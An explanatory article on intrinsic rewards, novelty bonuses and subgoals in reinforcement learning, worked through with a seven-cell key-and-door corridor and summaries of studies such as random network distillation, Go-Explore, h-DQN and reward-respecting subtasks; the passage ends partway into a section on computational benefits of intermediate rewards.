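# Intrinsic rewards and subgoals in reinforcement learning: can stepping-stone rewards be given a formal language?

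## What are intrinsic rewards and subgoals, and why are they used?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A designer chooses the reward so that maximizing it amounts to doing the task. For many tasks, the natural choice is a reward that comes only at the end, such as 1 for winning a game of backgammon and 0 for losing. This reward describes the task correctly but gives the agent almost nothing to learn from until the task ends.

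Designers therefore add rewards for earlier events. An intrinsic reward is one that the agent computes from its own experience, such as a reward for encountering something new. A subgoal is a condition to reach on the way to the goal, such as holding the key to a locked door. A "stepping-stone reward" is any reward given along the way, whatever its source. Whether a formal language can express stepping stones depends on what they consist of, which is easiest to see in the field's standard model of a task.

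### The model of a task

That model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) (the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′), a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the current state contains all the information from the past that is relevant to what happens next.

For example, suppose an agent is in a corridor of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6 from left to right. It starts in cell 3 and tries to move one cell left or right on each step. There is a key in cell 0, which the agent picks up when it arrives, and a locked door between cells 5 and 6. The agent stays where it is if it tries to move left from cell 0, or right from cell 5 without the key.

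| Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| key | | | start | | door on the right | goal |

Entering cell 6 with the key gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Every other step gives a reward of 0, and γ is 0.9. The state records the agent's cell and whether it has the key. It needs both because the best move in cell 3 is left before the agent has the key and right afterwards.

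A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

so a reward on step k counts γ to the power k−1. The shortest solution of the corridor takes three steps left and six steps right. Its only reward comes on step 9, and its return is 0.9⁸, about 0.43.

Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no fixed end, and it makes early reward worth more than late reward. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, shows the second effect on a row of cells much like this one. With γ = 1, every cell has the same value because the agent can always reach the goal eventually, so a detour is worth as much as the direct route. With γ = 0, only the cell next to the goal has any value. With γ = 0.9, the shortest path is worth the most.

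"Value" here has an exact meaning. The value function of a policy π gives the expected return from each state when the agent follows π from there on:

V_π(s) = E_π[G | start in s]

For the best policy the values satisfy Bellman's equation, which ties each state to its successors:

V*(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′)], where the sum is over the next states s′.

In the corridor, this gives 0.43 for the starting state, 0.59 for cell 0 just after the agent picks up the key, 0.81 for cell 3 with the key, and 1 for cell 5 with the key.

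### Why a sparse reward is hard to learn from

The corridor's reward is sparse: it is zero on almost every step. To see what that does to learning, consider a common way of estimating values from experience, temporal-difference learning. After each step from s to s′ with reward r, the agent corrects its estimate by a fraction η of the error:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Suppose all estimates start at zero. Until the agent first enters cell 6 with the key, every term in the bracket is zero, so the estimates don't change no matter how long the agent wanders. The first success corrects only the estimate for cell 5 with the key. If the agent walks the direct route from then on, each further success carries the information one state further back, and the estimate for the starting state first changes on the ninth success.

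The agent has to find its first reward by luck. A common exploration rule, ε-greedy, takes the action that currently looks best with probability 1 − ε and a random action otherwise. When all actions look equal and the agent breaks ties at random, it chooses every action at random. Murphy describes a related weakness as "dithering", where the agent keeps changing course and explores slowly.

An agent that chooses each step in the corridor by coin toss needs 24 steps on average to find the key and 42 more to reach cell 6. That total of 66 is manageable, though the direct route takes only 9. In a corridor ten times as long, with the start in cell 30 and the door before cell 60, the average is 6,330 steps against 90 for the direct route, so the average number of steps grows roughly with the square of the length. If any wrong step ended the episode, the difficulty would grow far faster. One attempt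 in 512 would succeed in the short corridor and about one in 10²⁷ in the long one.

### Adding a reward, and naming a subgoal

The standard remedy leaves the task's own reward in place and adds a second one:

total reward = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward

The extrinsic reward defines the task, and the designer ultimately judges the agent by it. The weight β sets how much the intrinsic term counts during learning. In *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) give the formula as a weighted average, λ × intrinsic + (1 − λ) × extrinsic. For λ below 1, this is equivalent to extrinsic + β × intrinsic with β = λ/(1 − λ), because multiplying every reward by the same positive constant does not change which policies are best. The intrinsic term may be a bonus for states the agent has rarely visited, or the error in its prediction of what comes next.

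A subgoal, by contrast, is a condition rather than a number. It either holds or does not, and the agent stops pursuing it once it holds. In the corridor, "the agent has the key" is a subgoal. The simplest way to turn a subgoal into a reward is to give 1 when the state meets the condition and 0 otherwise. Yu and colleagues, who discuss this form of reward for goals in general, point out that it is extremely sparse. Rewarding a subgoal therefore helps only if the agent is more likely to reach the subgoal by chance than to reach the goal by chance.

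The key passes that test. With a bonus of 1 for picking it up and β = 0.5, the agent gets its first reward of any kind after 24 random steps on average instead of 66. Once it has learned to fetch the key in three steps, its random search starts in cell 0, and the average episode length falls from 66 steps to 45. The bonus doesn't shorten the search from the key to the door, which still takes 42 random steps on average until the agent learns that part too. The return during training on the shortest route is now 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.9⁸, or about 0.84, but the designer still judges the finished agent by its return from the task, which is 0.43.

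### When reaching a subgoal pays

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Barto and Chentanez, 2004) describes an agent that sets its own subgoals and rewards itself for reaching them. Its environment is a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks that turn music on and off, and a toy monkey. The agent moves an eye, a hand and a marker, and it can flick the switch or kick the ball only when the eye and hand are both on the object. The monkey cries out if the bell rings while the room is dark and the music is on.

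The experimenters decided in advance that changes in light and sound were "salient" events. When such an event first happens, the agent creates an option for it, a kind of subroutine with its own policy and its own rule for stopping. This option stops exactly when the event occurs. On each occurrence the agent also receives an intrinsic reward:

intrinsic reward = τ × [1 − P(event | previous state)]

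Here τ is a constant, and P is the probability that the agent's learned model of that option gives to the event. With τ = 1, the agent gets a reward of 1 for an event that the model gave a probability of 0, and the reward for the same event falls to 0.1 once the model gives it a probability of 0.9.

The same event is therefore both the subgoal at which the option stops and the trigger for an intrinsic reward. The algorithm uses this reward only in the values by which the agent chooses what to do next, not in the values inside the options, from which it learns how to bring an event about. If the algorithm were applied to the corridor, the first pick-up of the key would create a "fetch the key" option and give a reward of τ, and later pick-ups would give smaller and smaller rewards as they became predictable.

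In the playroom, the agent mastered the light first and switched it on and off many times. As the intrinsic reward for easy events shrank, it moved on to harder ones. Singh, Barto and Chentanez then tested the agent with a sparse extrinsic reward, given only when it made the monkey cry, which takes a sequence of 14 actions. Averaged over 100 runs, an agent that also had the intrinsic reward needed fewer steps between cries than an agent with only the extrinsic reward.

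The room suited the method rather well, though, because the events that the experimenters had marked as salient are the same ones the cry requires: light on, music on, light off, bell. The comparison also does not separate the effect of the added reward from the effect of the skills it led the agent to learn. The researchers acknowledge the playroom's "toy" nature, and they describe reward for unexpected events as one of the simplest possibilities, with many limitations.

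### What "intrinsic" means

The term "intrinsic" comes from psychology, where intrinsically motivated behaviour is behaviour done for its own sake. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) traces the term to a 1950 study by Harry Harlow, whose rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without any explicit reward. In reinforcement learning the term has several meanings, and a reward can be intrinsic in one sense but not another.

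It can mean that the agent computes the reward itself, from its own counts, predictions or memories. It can mean that the reward has nothing to do with the particular task; Yu and colleagues lean this way when they describe intrinsic rewards as often disentangled from specific task objectives. And in loose usage it means whatever the designer adds to the task's reward. The same survey lists under intrinsic motivation a method that feeds knowledge in propositional logic to the agent as a reward, and knowledge of that kind need not come from the agent's experience at all. Four rewards that one might pay in the corridor show how the senses come apart:

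| Reward | Computed from the agent's experience? | Independent of the task? | Added by the designer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for entering cell 6 with the key | no | no | no |
| Fixed bonus for the key | no | no | yes |
| Bonus for an unpredicted pick-up of the key | yes | no | yes |
| Bonus for any seldom-visited state | yes | yes | yes |

The term "intrinsic" is clearest when it refers only to rewards that the agent computes from its own experience. Under this definition, the fixed bonus for the key is a stepping-stone reward but not an intrinsic one, even though it appears in the same place in the formula for total reward.

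The distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic rewards is a convention, and attempts to find a deeper one have failed. Barto objects to defining extrinsic rewards as those from outside the organism and intrinsic rewards as those from within, because an animal's reward signals all arise inside it, even those that follow a pat on the head, and curiosity usually needs an object in the outside world. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in a 2010 paper that shares the main title *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, reject a distinction based on learning, which comes from an older psychological theory that exploring is rewarding only because the animal has come to associate it with food or safety. Children explore very soon after birth, when they have had little chance to form the association, and exploring keeps its appeal without fresh pairings with food.

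They conclude that "no hard and fast features" distinguish the two kinds of reward, which differ only in how directly the rewarded behaviour bears on evolutionary success. Part of their evidence is a computer search for the reward functions that serve simulated animals best. The search found functions that reward opening boxes as well as eating. Barto holds the same view and compares the distinction to the one between basic and applied research, which is real but hard to identify from a single experiment.

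An artificial agent has no evolutionary success to measure against, so its designer separates task rewards from aids to learning by choosing the reward on which to judge the agent. But a learner that receives only the total reward will learn the same thing from a reward of 0.5 for the key whether that reward is part of the task or an aid to learning it. The playroom agent can treat the two kinds of reward differently only because its algorithm receives them as separate quantities.

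### What a language for stepping stones must state

It is not possible to tell from the number alone what a reward is for, so a language for stepping stones would also have to state when the agent has reached one, as a condition that a program can check. "Holding the key" is easy to check because the corridor's state records it. In the playroom the condition is a change in light or sound, so the program has to compare one moment with the next.

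The language must also specify the reward for reaching the stepping stone and how repetition affects it. The reward could be a fixed 0.5 for the key, or it could shrink as the event becomes predictable.

It must also state why the stepping stone helps, which depends partly on the agent and partly on how the stepping stone is connected to the goal. Singh, Lewis and colleagues argue that a major function of intrinsic rewards is to compensate for an agent's limitations, such as a life too short to learn the best policy from the task's reward alone. With unlimited time and a suitable learning method, an agent in the corridor would need no bonus. The playroom algorithm includes an exact condition for each event and an exact formula for the reward, but does not specify how the light, a stepping stone, is connected to the monkey, the goal.

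That omission matters when a designer has to choose between stepping stones. A bonus for reaching cell 5, next to the door, for the first time is as easy to write down as a bonus for getting the key, and cell 5 is on the shortest solution. But an agent that goes there without the key is further from the reward, so the value of its state falls from 0.43 to 0.35. Fetching the key raises the value to 0.59. The designer can compute these values only by solving the task first. To explain in advance why the key is the better choice, the designer has to state that the door opens only for an agent that holds the key.

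## Does rewarding novelty lead an agent to a distant reward?

A designer who cannot tell which stepping stone matters can reward all of them by giving the agent a bonus for reaching any state it has rarely visited. The designer then doesn't have to specify subgoals involving keys or doors. Whether the bonus leads the agent to the goal depends on where the rarely visited states are and how long the bonus lasts.

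### Counting visits

The simplest novelty bonus uses N(s), the number of visits the agent has made to state s, including the current one:

intrinsic reward = 1/√N(s)

The first visit pays 1, the second 0.71, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1.

Suppose an agent in the corridor looks one step ahead, moves to whichever state would give the larger bonus, and breaks ties at random. The table shows a run in which it goes right first. The agent starts in cell 3, which counts as a visit.

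| Steps | Cells entered | Bonus if N counts cell and key | Bonus if N counts cell only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 4, 5 | 1 each | 1 each |
| 3–5 | 5 again (door stays shut), 4, 3 | 0.71 each | 0.71 each |
| 6–8 | 2, 1, 0 (key) | 1 each | 1 each |
| 9–10 | 1, 2 | 1 each | 0.71 each |
| 11–13 | 3, 4, 5 | 1 each | 0.58 each |
| 14 | 6 (goal) | 1 | 1 |

As the bonus near the locked door falls, the agent turns back, and it reaches the goal on step 14. Depending on how it breaks ties, it needs between 9 and 16 steps, while an agent that chooses each move by coin toss needs 66 on average.

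The last column shows how much this depends on how a state is defined. If the count includes whether the agent holds the key, every cell becomes new again after the pick-up, and the bonus leads the agent straight to the door. If the count covers only the agent's position, the agent gets the same bonus for going left or right at each of its first four choices after the pick-up. So even without rewarding the key, the designer had to know that holding it matters.

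Learning agents don't usually look ahead like this. They learn values from the total reward, so a bonus far from the start takes as long to affect the first move as any other equally distant reward. The bonus also shrinks in the meantime, so the values they are estimating keep changing.

### Novelty when every screen is new

In a video game, almost every screen differs from all earlier ones in some pixel, so its true count is 1 and the agent receives the full count bonus almost everywhere. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) addressed this with pseudo-counts. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, by Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), describes them as follows.

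The agent trains a density model, which gives each screen a probability based on the screens so far. Let ρ be the probability of the current screen, and ρ′ its probability if the model trained on that screen once more. A model that kept real counts would have ρ = N/n after n screens, and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving these two equations for N gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If the extra training raises the probability from 0.25 to 0.40, the pseudo-count is 1 and the bonus, 1/√N̂, is 1. If it raises the probability only to 0.28, the pseudo-count is 6 and the bonus is 0.41. A screen the agent has never seen can still have a high pseudo-count if it resembles familiar ones.

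The intrinsic curiosity module, which Pathak and colleagues introduced in 2017, rewards surprise instead. It has three parts. An embedding φ turns each screen into a short list of numbers. An inverse model looks at φ(s) and φ(s′) and guesses which action led from one to the other. A forward model looks at φ(s) and the action and predicts φ(s′). The bonus is the forward model's squared error:

intrinsic reward = ‖predicted φ(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

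The agent trains the embedding φ through the inverse model, which encourages φ to keep only the features that the agent's actions influence. If φ kept other features too, the agent could earn a bonus for failing to predict clouds drifting across the background.

Random network distillation (RND) drops the prediction of the future altogether. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, start with a neural network f that has random weights and never changes. A second network, the predictor, trains on the agent's screens to reproduce f's output, and its squared error is the bonus:

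intrinsic reward = ‖predictor(s) − f(s)‖²

The output of f is arbitrary and serves only as something for the predictor to learn. The predictor learns it best on the kinds of screen it has trained on most. The researchers checked this on images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on many zeros and varying numbers of another digit, and its error on new images of that other digit fell as it trained on more examples of it.

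### What the bonuses achieved

The standard test for these methods is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of connected rooms full of traps. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), to get the first reward the player must climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down again, walk left, jump over an enemy and climb another ladder to a key. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning agent with ε-greedy exploration, scored 0 after 200 million frames.

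Burda and colleagues trained three agents on this game with PPO, a common training algorithm. The agent without a bonus averaged 2,497 points and the agent with RND averaged 8,152, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. The third agent, which received a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen, reached only 400. RND also raised scores on Venture (from 0 to 1,859) and Private Eye (from 105 to 8,666). It made little difference on Gravitar, Solaris and Pitfall!, and no agent scored above zero on Pitfall!.

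The first level of Montezuma's Revenge also showed the limits of the method. It has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. The last room is behind two doors, so the agent has to save two keys by leaving two easier doors shut, although opening them would earn an immediate reward. The RND agent rarely found this strategy. According to the researchers, the bonus is enough for short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not for plans that coordinate decisions over a long time.

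In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments with prediction error as the only reward and no signal that an episode had ended. With features from an inverse model, the curious agent collected more game points than a random one in 75% of the Atari games. The design of the games partly explains this result. In Breakout, every brick that the ball destroys produces a new pattern and also earns a point, and the researchers suggest that game designers often use novelty to guide players. Where novelty did not coincide with points, the curious agent could do worse than the random one.

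The same study tested a distant reward in a 3D maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 only when it reached the goal. It did not find the goal in any trial without curiosity, but with curiosity it typically learned to get there every time.

The bonus raised the average score on four of five Atari games with sparse rewards, but the researchers ran only three training runs per setting. On Montezuma's Revenge the average rose from 1,783 to 2,505, while on Private Eye it fell from 5,020 to 3,037. On Venture it rose from 0 to 416 with a standard error of 416, which is what one run scoring points and two scoring zero would give. The researchers saw no large difference and suspected that the weight on the bonus needed tuning.

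Ali Taïga and colleagues then compared the bonuses on the same learner, Rainbow, a stronger descendant of DQN. They paired it in turn with RND, the curiosity module and two versions of pseudo-counts, which used the density models CTS and PixelCNN. After tuning each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, they trained on 60 Atari games for 200 million frames per game. RND and both pseudo-counts averaged close to 5,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, far above ε-greedy exploration. On the other six games that researchers had classed as hard to explore, the training curves showed no visible advantage for any bonus, and on Gravitar ε-greedy was clearly better.

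Across the whole suite, gains on some games roughly cancelled losses on others. After 50 million frames, the CTS bonus had raised the score on Seaquest from 4,916 to 19,228 and cut the score on Robotank from 62.2 to 4.6. Neither tuning on five other games nor training for a billion frames changed this overall result.

Results on Venture help to reconcile the two sets of findings. PPO without a bonus had scored 0 there, so RND looked indispensable. But Rainbow with plain ε-greedy exploration scored 1,460 after 50 million frames, about the same as Rainbow with RND. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow's replay buffer partly substitutes for a bonus, because it lets the agent train many times on a rare but important step. An earlier version of their study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), also notes that they tested the RND bonus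 without the other techniques in the original RND system. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the bonus as a general aid for a strong learner than against every system that contains one.

### The noisy television

Prediction error can be high for reasons other than novelty. The outcome may be random, the model may lack necessary information or be too simple, or training may have failed to find a good predictor. In the best-known failure, an agent rewarded for prediction error can earn reward forever by watching a television that shows random static, because it can never predict what the screen will show next.

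If such a television in cell 3 of the corridor yields a weighted bonus of 0.05 on every step, then with γ = 0.9, watching it forever has a return of 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5. Fetching the key and walking to the goal has a return of 0.43 from the task. Leaving aside any other bonuses, even this small bonus makes it better for the agent to stay where it is.

Burda and colleagues built this thought experiment into their maze by adding a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently after long training. The inverse model's filter did not solve the problem because it can remove only things the agent does not affect, such as clouds, and the agent's own action changes the channel.

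The problem can also arise without a television. In the Montezuma's Revenge experiment, the emulator sometimes repeated the previous action at random. The agent with the forward-prediction bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, since it could never predict whether its next step would take it across the boundary. RND avoids this source of error because f always gives the same output for the same screen.

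### Bonuses that fade, and how much to pay

A novelty bonus must shrink, or the agent would never stop exploring, but it can shrink before the agent has made use of it. Burda and colleagues describe intrinsic rewards as transitory "stepping-stones to nearby novel states", which the policy has to learn to exploit while they last. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) identifies a serious drawback of RND: the bonus vanishes once the predictor becomes good at imitating f in general. In the billion-frame runs of Ali Taïga and colleagues, scores on the hard games mostly levelled off and sometimes fell. They suggest that the bonuses may have collapsed, leaving the agents without even ε-greedy exploration.

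In the long corridor, where the agent starts in cell 30, it can stop returning to a frontier. Suppose the agent has explored as far left as cell 10 and then spends many episodes on the right. Cell 9 is still new and gives a bonus of 1, but it is 21 steps from the start, so the bonus adds only 0.9²⁰, or 0.12, to the return. A cell next to the start still gives a bonus of 0.13 on its sixtieth visit.

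One remedy is to reset the counts at the start of every episode, which gives an episodic bonus. The agent then receives the full bonus along the path to an old frontier in every episode. But the bonus also distorts the task. In the short corridor with β = 0.5, the direct route has a total return of 3.49 under an episodic count bonus. Walking to the locked door and back before fetching the key has a total return of 3.79, although this detour lowers the return from the task from 0.43 to 0.28. The detour's advantage is permanent, whereas under a global bonus, which counts visits over all of training, it would disappear as the counts grow. The case for resetting is stronger when the layout changes between episodes, because a cell that the agent knows well from earlier layouts may now contain the key.

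The episodic bonus is a choice about counts and is easy to confuse with a choice about returns in the RND experiments. In those experiments, an agent explored more rooms when its intrinsic return continued past "game over" than when the return stopped there.

The weight β sets how strongly the bonus influences the agent, and no single value suits all bonuses. In the sweeps on Montezuma's Revenge by Ali Taïga and colleagues, the best β was 0.00005 for RND, 0.005 for the curiosity module, 0.0005 for pseudo-counts with CTS and 0.1 for pseudo-counts with PixelCNN. Some of this spread arises because squared errors and counts have different scales. But the two pseudo-count methods both give a bonus of 1/√N̂, and their best weights still differ by a factor of 200. On a new task with a sparse reward, β is hard to tune because most settings produce no score at all.

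### Storing the frontier

Go-Explore replaces the fading bonus with a memory. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argue that earlier methods fail in two ways. In "detachment", the algorithm loses track of places worth exploring from, as in the long corridor. In "derailment", random exploratory actions keep the agent from returning to such a place.

The algorithm keeps an archive of states it has reached and groups similar states into cells. In each round it selects a cell, returns to it without exploring on the way, explores from there, and adds any new cells to the archive. It also replaces a stored route when it finds a better one. In the simplest version, it returns to a cell by restoring a saved state of the simulator. The successful action sequences it finds may fail if anything in the environment varies, so a second phase uses them as demonstrations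 to train a policy that can cope with randomness.

On Montezuma's Revenge the trained policies averaged 43,791 points, nearly four times the previous best under the same rules. They averaged 6,954 on Pitfall!, just above the human average, where earlier methods had scored nothing under those rules. When the researchers defined cells by room, position, level and keys instead of by shrunken screen images, the score on Montezuma's Revenge rose to 1.7 million. As in the corridor, including the key in the description of a state gave the algorithm information about the task.

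The most direct comparison with a bonus used a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf and was rewarded only for success. An agent with a count bonus used the same cells as Go-Explore and had a billion frames, 50 times as many. It earned bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably, and never received the task's reward. Go-Explore found successful routes for all four shelves, and the policies trained on those routes succeeded in 99% of trials.

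However, restoring a simulator's state is a large advantage that a physical robot doesn't have. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gap comes from remembering the frontier and how much from returning to it directly. Ecoffet and colleagues also developed a version that uses a learned policy to return to the frontier instead of restoring states.

### Combining motives

Since 2025, researchers have continued to fix problems with individual bonuses. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses inconsistency in RND's bonus by sampling the target network's output from a normal distribution. Its analysis of how the resulting reward converges assumes that the distributions for different states are independent. According to the paper, this may not hold in practice, because a neural network can give similar states similar distributions.

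Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda published in September, instead compares how different intrinsic rewards fail and asks whether they can compensate for one another. One candidate is empowerment, which measures how much an agent's choice of action determines the next state:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

Here H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term is high if many next states are possible, and the second is low if the agent's action determines which one occurs. An agent with this reward has no reason to watch static, which it cannot control. But it may spend all its time flipping a switch that has many settings, a failure that Belikov calls "camping on a toy". Empowerment can also give the agent no reason to move. In the corridor, every state before the goal offers two actions with two different outcomes,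 so one-step empowerment is 1 bit in all of them.

An agent can instead be rewarded for learning progress, the amount by which its predictions improve after new experience. Static is pure noise, so the agent's predictions of it do not improve and the reward stops. Burda and colleagues had found that such measures require a lot of computation at scale. Belikov also gives a case where adding novelty helps. An agent rewarded for making its skills easy to tell apart can succeed by taking tiny steps in different directions, and a bonus for distance from earlier states would push it outward.

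Belikov doubts that any reward based on information can prevent camping by itself, and looks for a remedy in the environment. In the proposed predator–prey world, each action uses energy, and an agent low on energy moves more weakly and less predictably. If the agent stayed at the toy, it would eventually have less control, and so receive less empowerment reward, until it went to find food. The planned tests place a controllable toy and a noisy television in that world, and compare agents whose energy affects their actions with agents whose energy does not.

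## What does a subgoal add that a reward does not?

A bonus for the key only increases the agent's total reward when the agent picks it up. The subgoal "the agent has the key" also marks when fetching the key is finished. The agent can therefore learn to fetch the key as a separate skill, reuse that skill in another task, and plan with it as if it were a single action.

### Options

Such a skill is an option, like those that the playroom agent created for changes in light and sound. The formal definition, which Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced in 1999, has three parts:

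- an initiation set, the states in which it may start
- a policy π, which chooses actions while the option runs
- a termination function β(s), the probability that the option stops in state s

In the corridor, a "fetch the key" option may start in any state where the agent doesn't have the key. Its policy π always moves left, and its termination probability β is 1 once the agent has the key and 0 before that. The subgoal determines β, and a reward for reaching the subgoal can train π.

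In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of agents that make decisions on several timescales, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) call this training signal an option reward and keep it separate from the environment's reward. Unlike a bonus added to the total reward, an option reward of 0.5 for the key affects only how the agent fetches it. A higher-level policy can still use the environment's reward to decide whether to fetch the key.

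To plan with an option, the agent needs to predict what reward it will collect and where it will stop. An option model gives both:

r(s, o) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + … + γ^(K−1) R_K]

p(s′ | s, o) = Σ γ^k × Pr(option o stops in s′ after k steps), where the sum is over k

Here K is the number of steps the option takes. Because p already includes the discount, a planner can treat options and single actions alike:

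V(s) ← max over o of [r(s, o) + Σ p(s′ | s, o) V(s′)], where the sum is over s′

From the corridor's start, "fetch the key" takes three steps and collects no reward, so its model has r = 0 and p = 0.9³ = 0.73 for ending in cell 0 with the key. That state has a value of 0.59, so a single update gives the start its correct value of 0.73 × 0.59 = 0.43.

Value iteration is a planning method that sweeps through all states and applies this update to each. If all values start at zero, it needs nine sweeps to compute the start state's correct value with single actions, and seven with the "fetch the key" option. Adding a second option that walks right to the goal once the agent has the key reduces this to two. These counts exclude the work of learning the options and their models, which is worthwhile if the agent can reuse them. For example, if the designer moves the goal to another room that the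 same key opens, the agent can still fetch the key in the same way, but the values it learned for the old task are wrong.

### One level picks subgoals, the other reaches them

*Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2016) describes a simple system of this kind, h-DQN, built from two DQN learners. The upper one, the meta-controller, picks a subgoal based on the state. The lower one, the controller, chooses actions until it reaches the subgoal or the episode ends, and then the meta-controller picks again. The controller receives a reward of 1 for reaching the subgoal and 0 otherwise. The meta-controller learns from the extrinsic reward that accumulates while the controller acts.

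The meta-controller discounts once per subgoal rather than once per step. In the corridor, choosing the key and then cell 6 as subgoals would have a value of 0.9 for the meta-controller, however many steps each takes. Only the controller's return is higher when it reaches a subgoal in fewer steps, because its own reward is discounted at each step.

The first test was a chain of six states in which the agent starts in state 2 and the episode ends in state 1. Moving left always works, but moving right takes the agent left half the time. The final reward is 1 if the agent has visited state 6 and 0.01 otherwise. Ordinary Q-learning, which learns a value for each action in each state, learned to go straight to state 1 and earn 0.01. The two-level agent, with every state available as a subgoal, averaged 0.13. An agent that always tries to move right reaches state 6 in one episode out of five, so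 the best possible average is about 0.21.

In Montezuma's Revenge, h-DQN learned to fetch the first key and open a door, scoring about 400 points per episode, while DQN scored 0. The subgoals came partly from the researchers, who built a custom program to detect candidate objects on the screen, such as ladders, doors and the key. The agent still had to learn which ones were worth pursuing. According to Kulkarni and colleagues, to play the whole game it would also need to discover objects automatically, remember recent events and be able to interrupt an option.

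Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, measure what an agent loses when it cannot interrupt a subtask. Normally β determines both when a subtask is complete and when the agent may choose a different one, but they separate the two. After an unlucky random move, another subtask may be a better choice even though the current one is unfinished. In their small grid world, each step gives a reward of −1, so each return below is the average episode length with a minus sign.

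| | Agent commits to each subtask when deployed | Agent reconsiders at every step when deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Upper level trained for commitment | −12 | −11 |
| Upper level trained for reconsidering | −14 | −8 |

The subtasks and their completion conditions are the same in all four cases. Letting the trained agent reconsider saves one step, and retraining it to act that way saves three more. Liu and Jing prove that neither change can reduce the return in a two-level hierarchy if the upper level's policy is optimal for the way of acting it was trained for. They still recommend commitment while the agent collects experience, because it helps exploration. A subgoal's description therefore has to state both when the subgoal is complete and whether the agent may abandon it.

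### Keeping the task's reward

A controller that earns reward only for reaching its subgoal will ignore any penalties on the way. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show the problem in a world of two rooms joined by a hallway. The hallway is a bottleneck, a common choice of subgoal, because every route between the rooms passes through it. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, but each step in a region between the start and the hallway gives a reward of -1. An option trained to reach the hallway by the shortest path goes straight through this region, even though the best route to the goal goes around it.

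Their remedy is to keep the original reward while the option runs and add a bonus for the state in which it stops. The option maximizes

E[R₁ + γR₂ + … + γ^(K−1) R_K + γ^(K−1) z(S_K)]

where the stopping value is

z(s) = v̂(s) + (w̄ − w) × x(s)

Here v̂(s) is the agent's current estimate of the value of state s on the main task. The estimate is a weighted sum of features, and x(s) is the feature that the option should attain, for example 1 in the hallway and 0 elsewhere. That feature has weight w in the estimate, and w̄ is a higher, optimistic weight. If w̄ equalled w, the subtask would approximate the main task, and solving it would probably add nothing.

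The option stops wherever z(s) is at least as high as the estimated value of continuing. In the second room, an agent near the hallway returns to the hallway to collect the bonus, while an agent near the goal goes to the goal. An agent following the option can therefore skip the subgoal when another outcome is worth more.

The option's path depended on the size of the bonus. It went around the penalized region when w̄ = 1 but took the shortest path through it when w̄ = 100. Because γ was 0.99, each step of delay reduced a bonus of 100 by about 1, as much as the penalty for a step through the region.

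Sutton and colleagues then measured how quickly value iteration found the value of the start state with each option. Planning was much faster with the reward-respecting option than with single actions alone, but slower with the shortest-path option. The planner has to do one more look-ahead at every state for each added option, and the shortest-path option was rarely part of a good route.

A larger test had four rooms, moves that went in a random wrong direction a third of the time, and four options of each kind:

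- Reward-respecting options aimed for the four hallways, with w̄ = 1.
- Shortest-path options aimed for the same hallways but ignored the task's reward.
- Eigenoptions followed intrinsic rewards that the researchers computed from how the states are connected, without regard to the task.
- Option-critic options had no subtasks at all. A learning algorithm adjusted their policies and stopping rules directly to increase the task's reward.

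Planning was fastest with the reward-respecting options, followed by shortest-path options, eigenoptions and option-critic options. Planning with single actions alone started slowly but ended slightly ahead of everything else. That lead may mean little, because the plotted values were the planner's own estimates, and some exceeded the highest possible value.

Option-critic did poorly even though its options also respect the task's reward. Sutton and colleagues attribute this to where the options learned. The options reliably led the agent to the goal from the start but behaved almost at random in states it seldom visited, and the planner updated all states equally.

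These results favour keeping the task's reward, but the researchers designed the worlds so that ignoring it would hurt performance. They also chose the hallways as subgoals themselves. Their method reduces finding options to choosing features, but leaves open how to choose them.

### When paying for subgoals saves work

In *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2022) calculate exactly how much computation a subgoal reward can save. They assume that actions have no random effects, that all subgoal rewards are equal, and that the agent plans by value iteration, starting from zero values. Their most important assumption is that subgoals are "one-way", meaning the agent can enter each at most once per episode.

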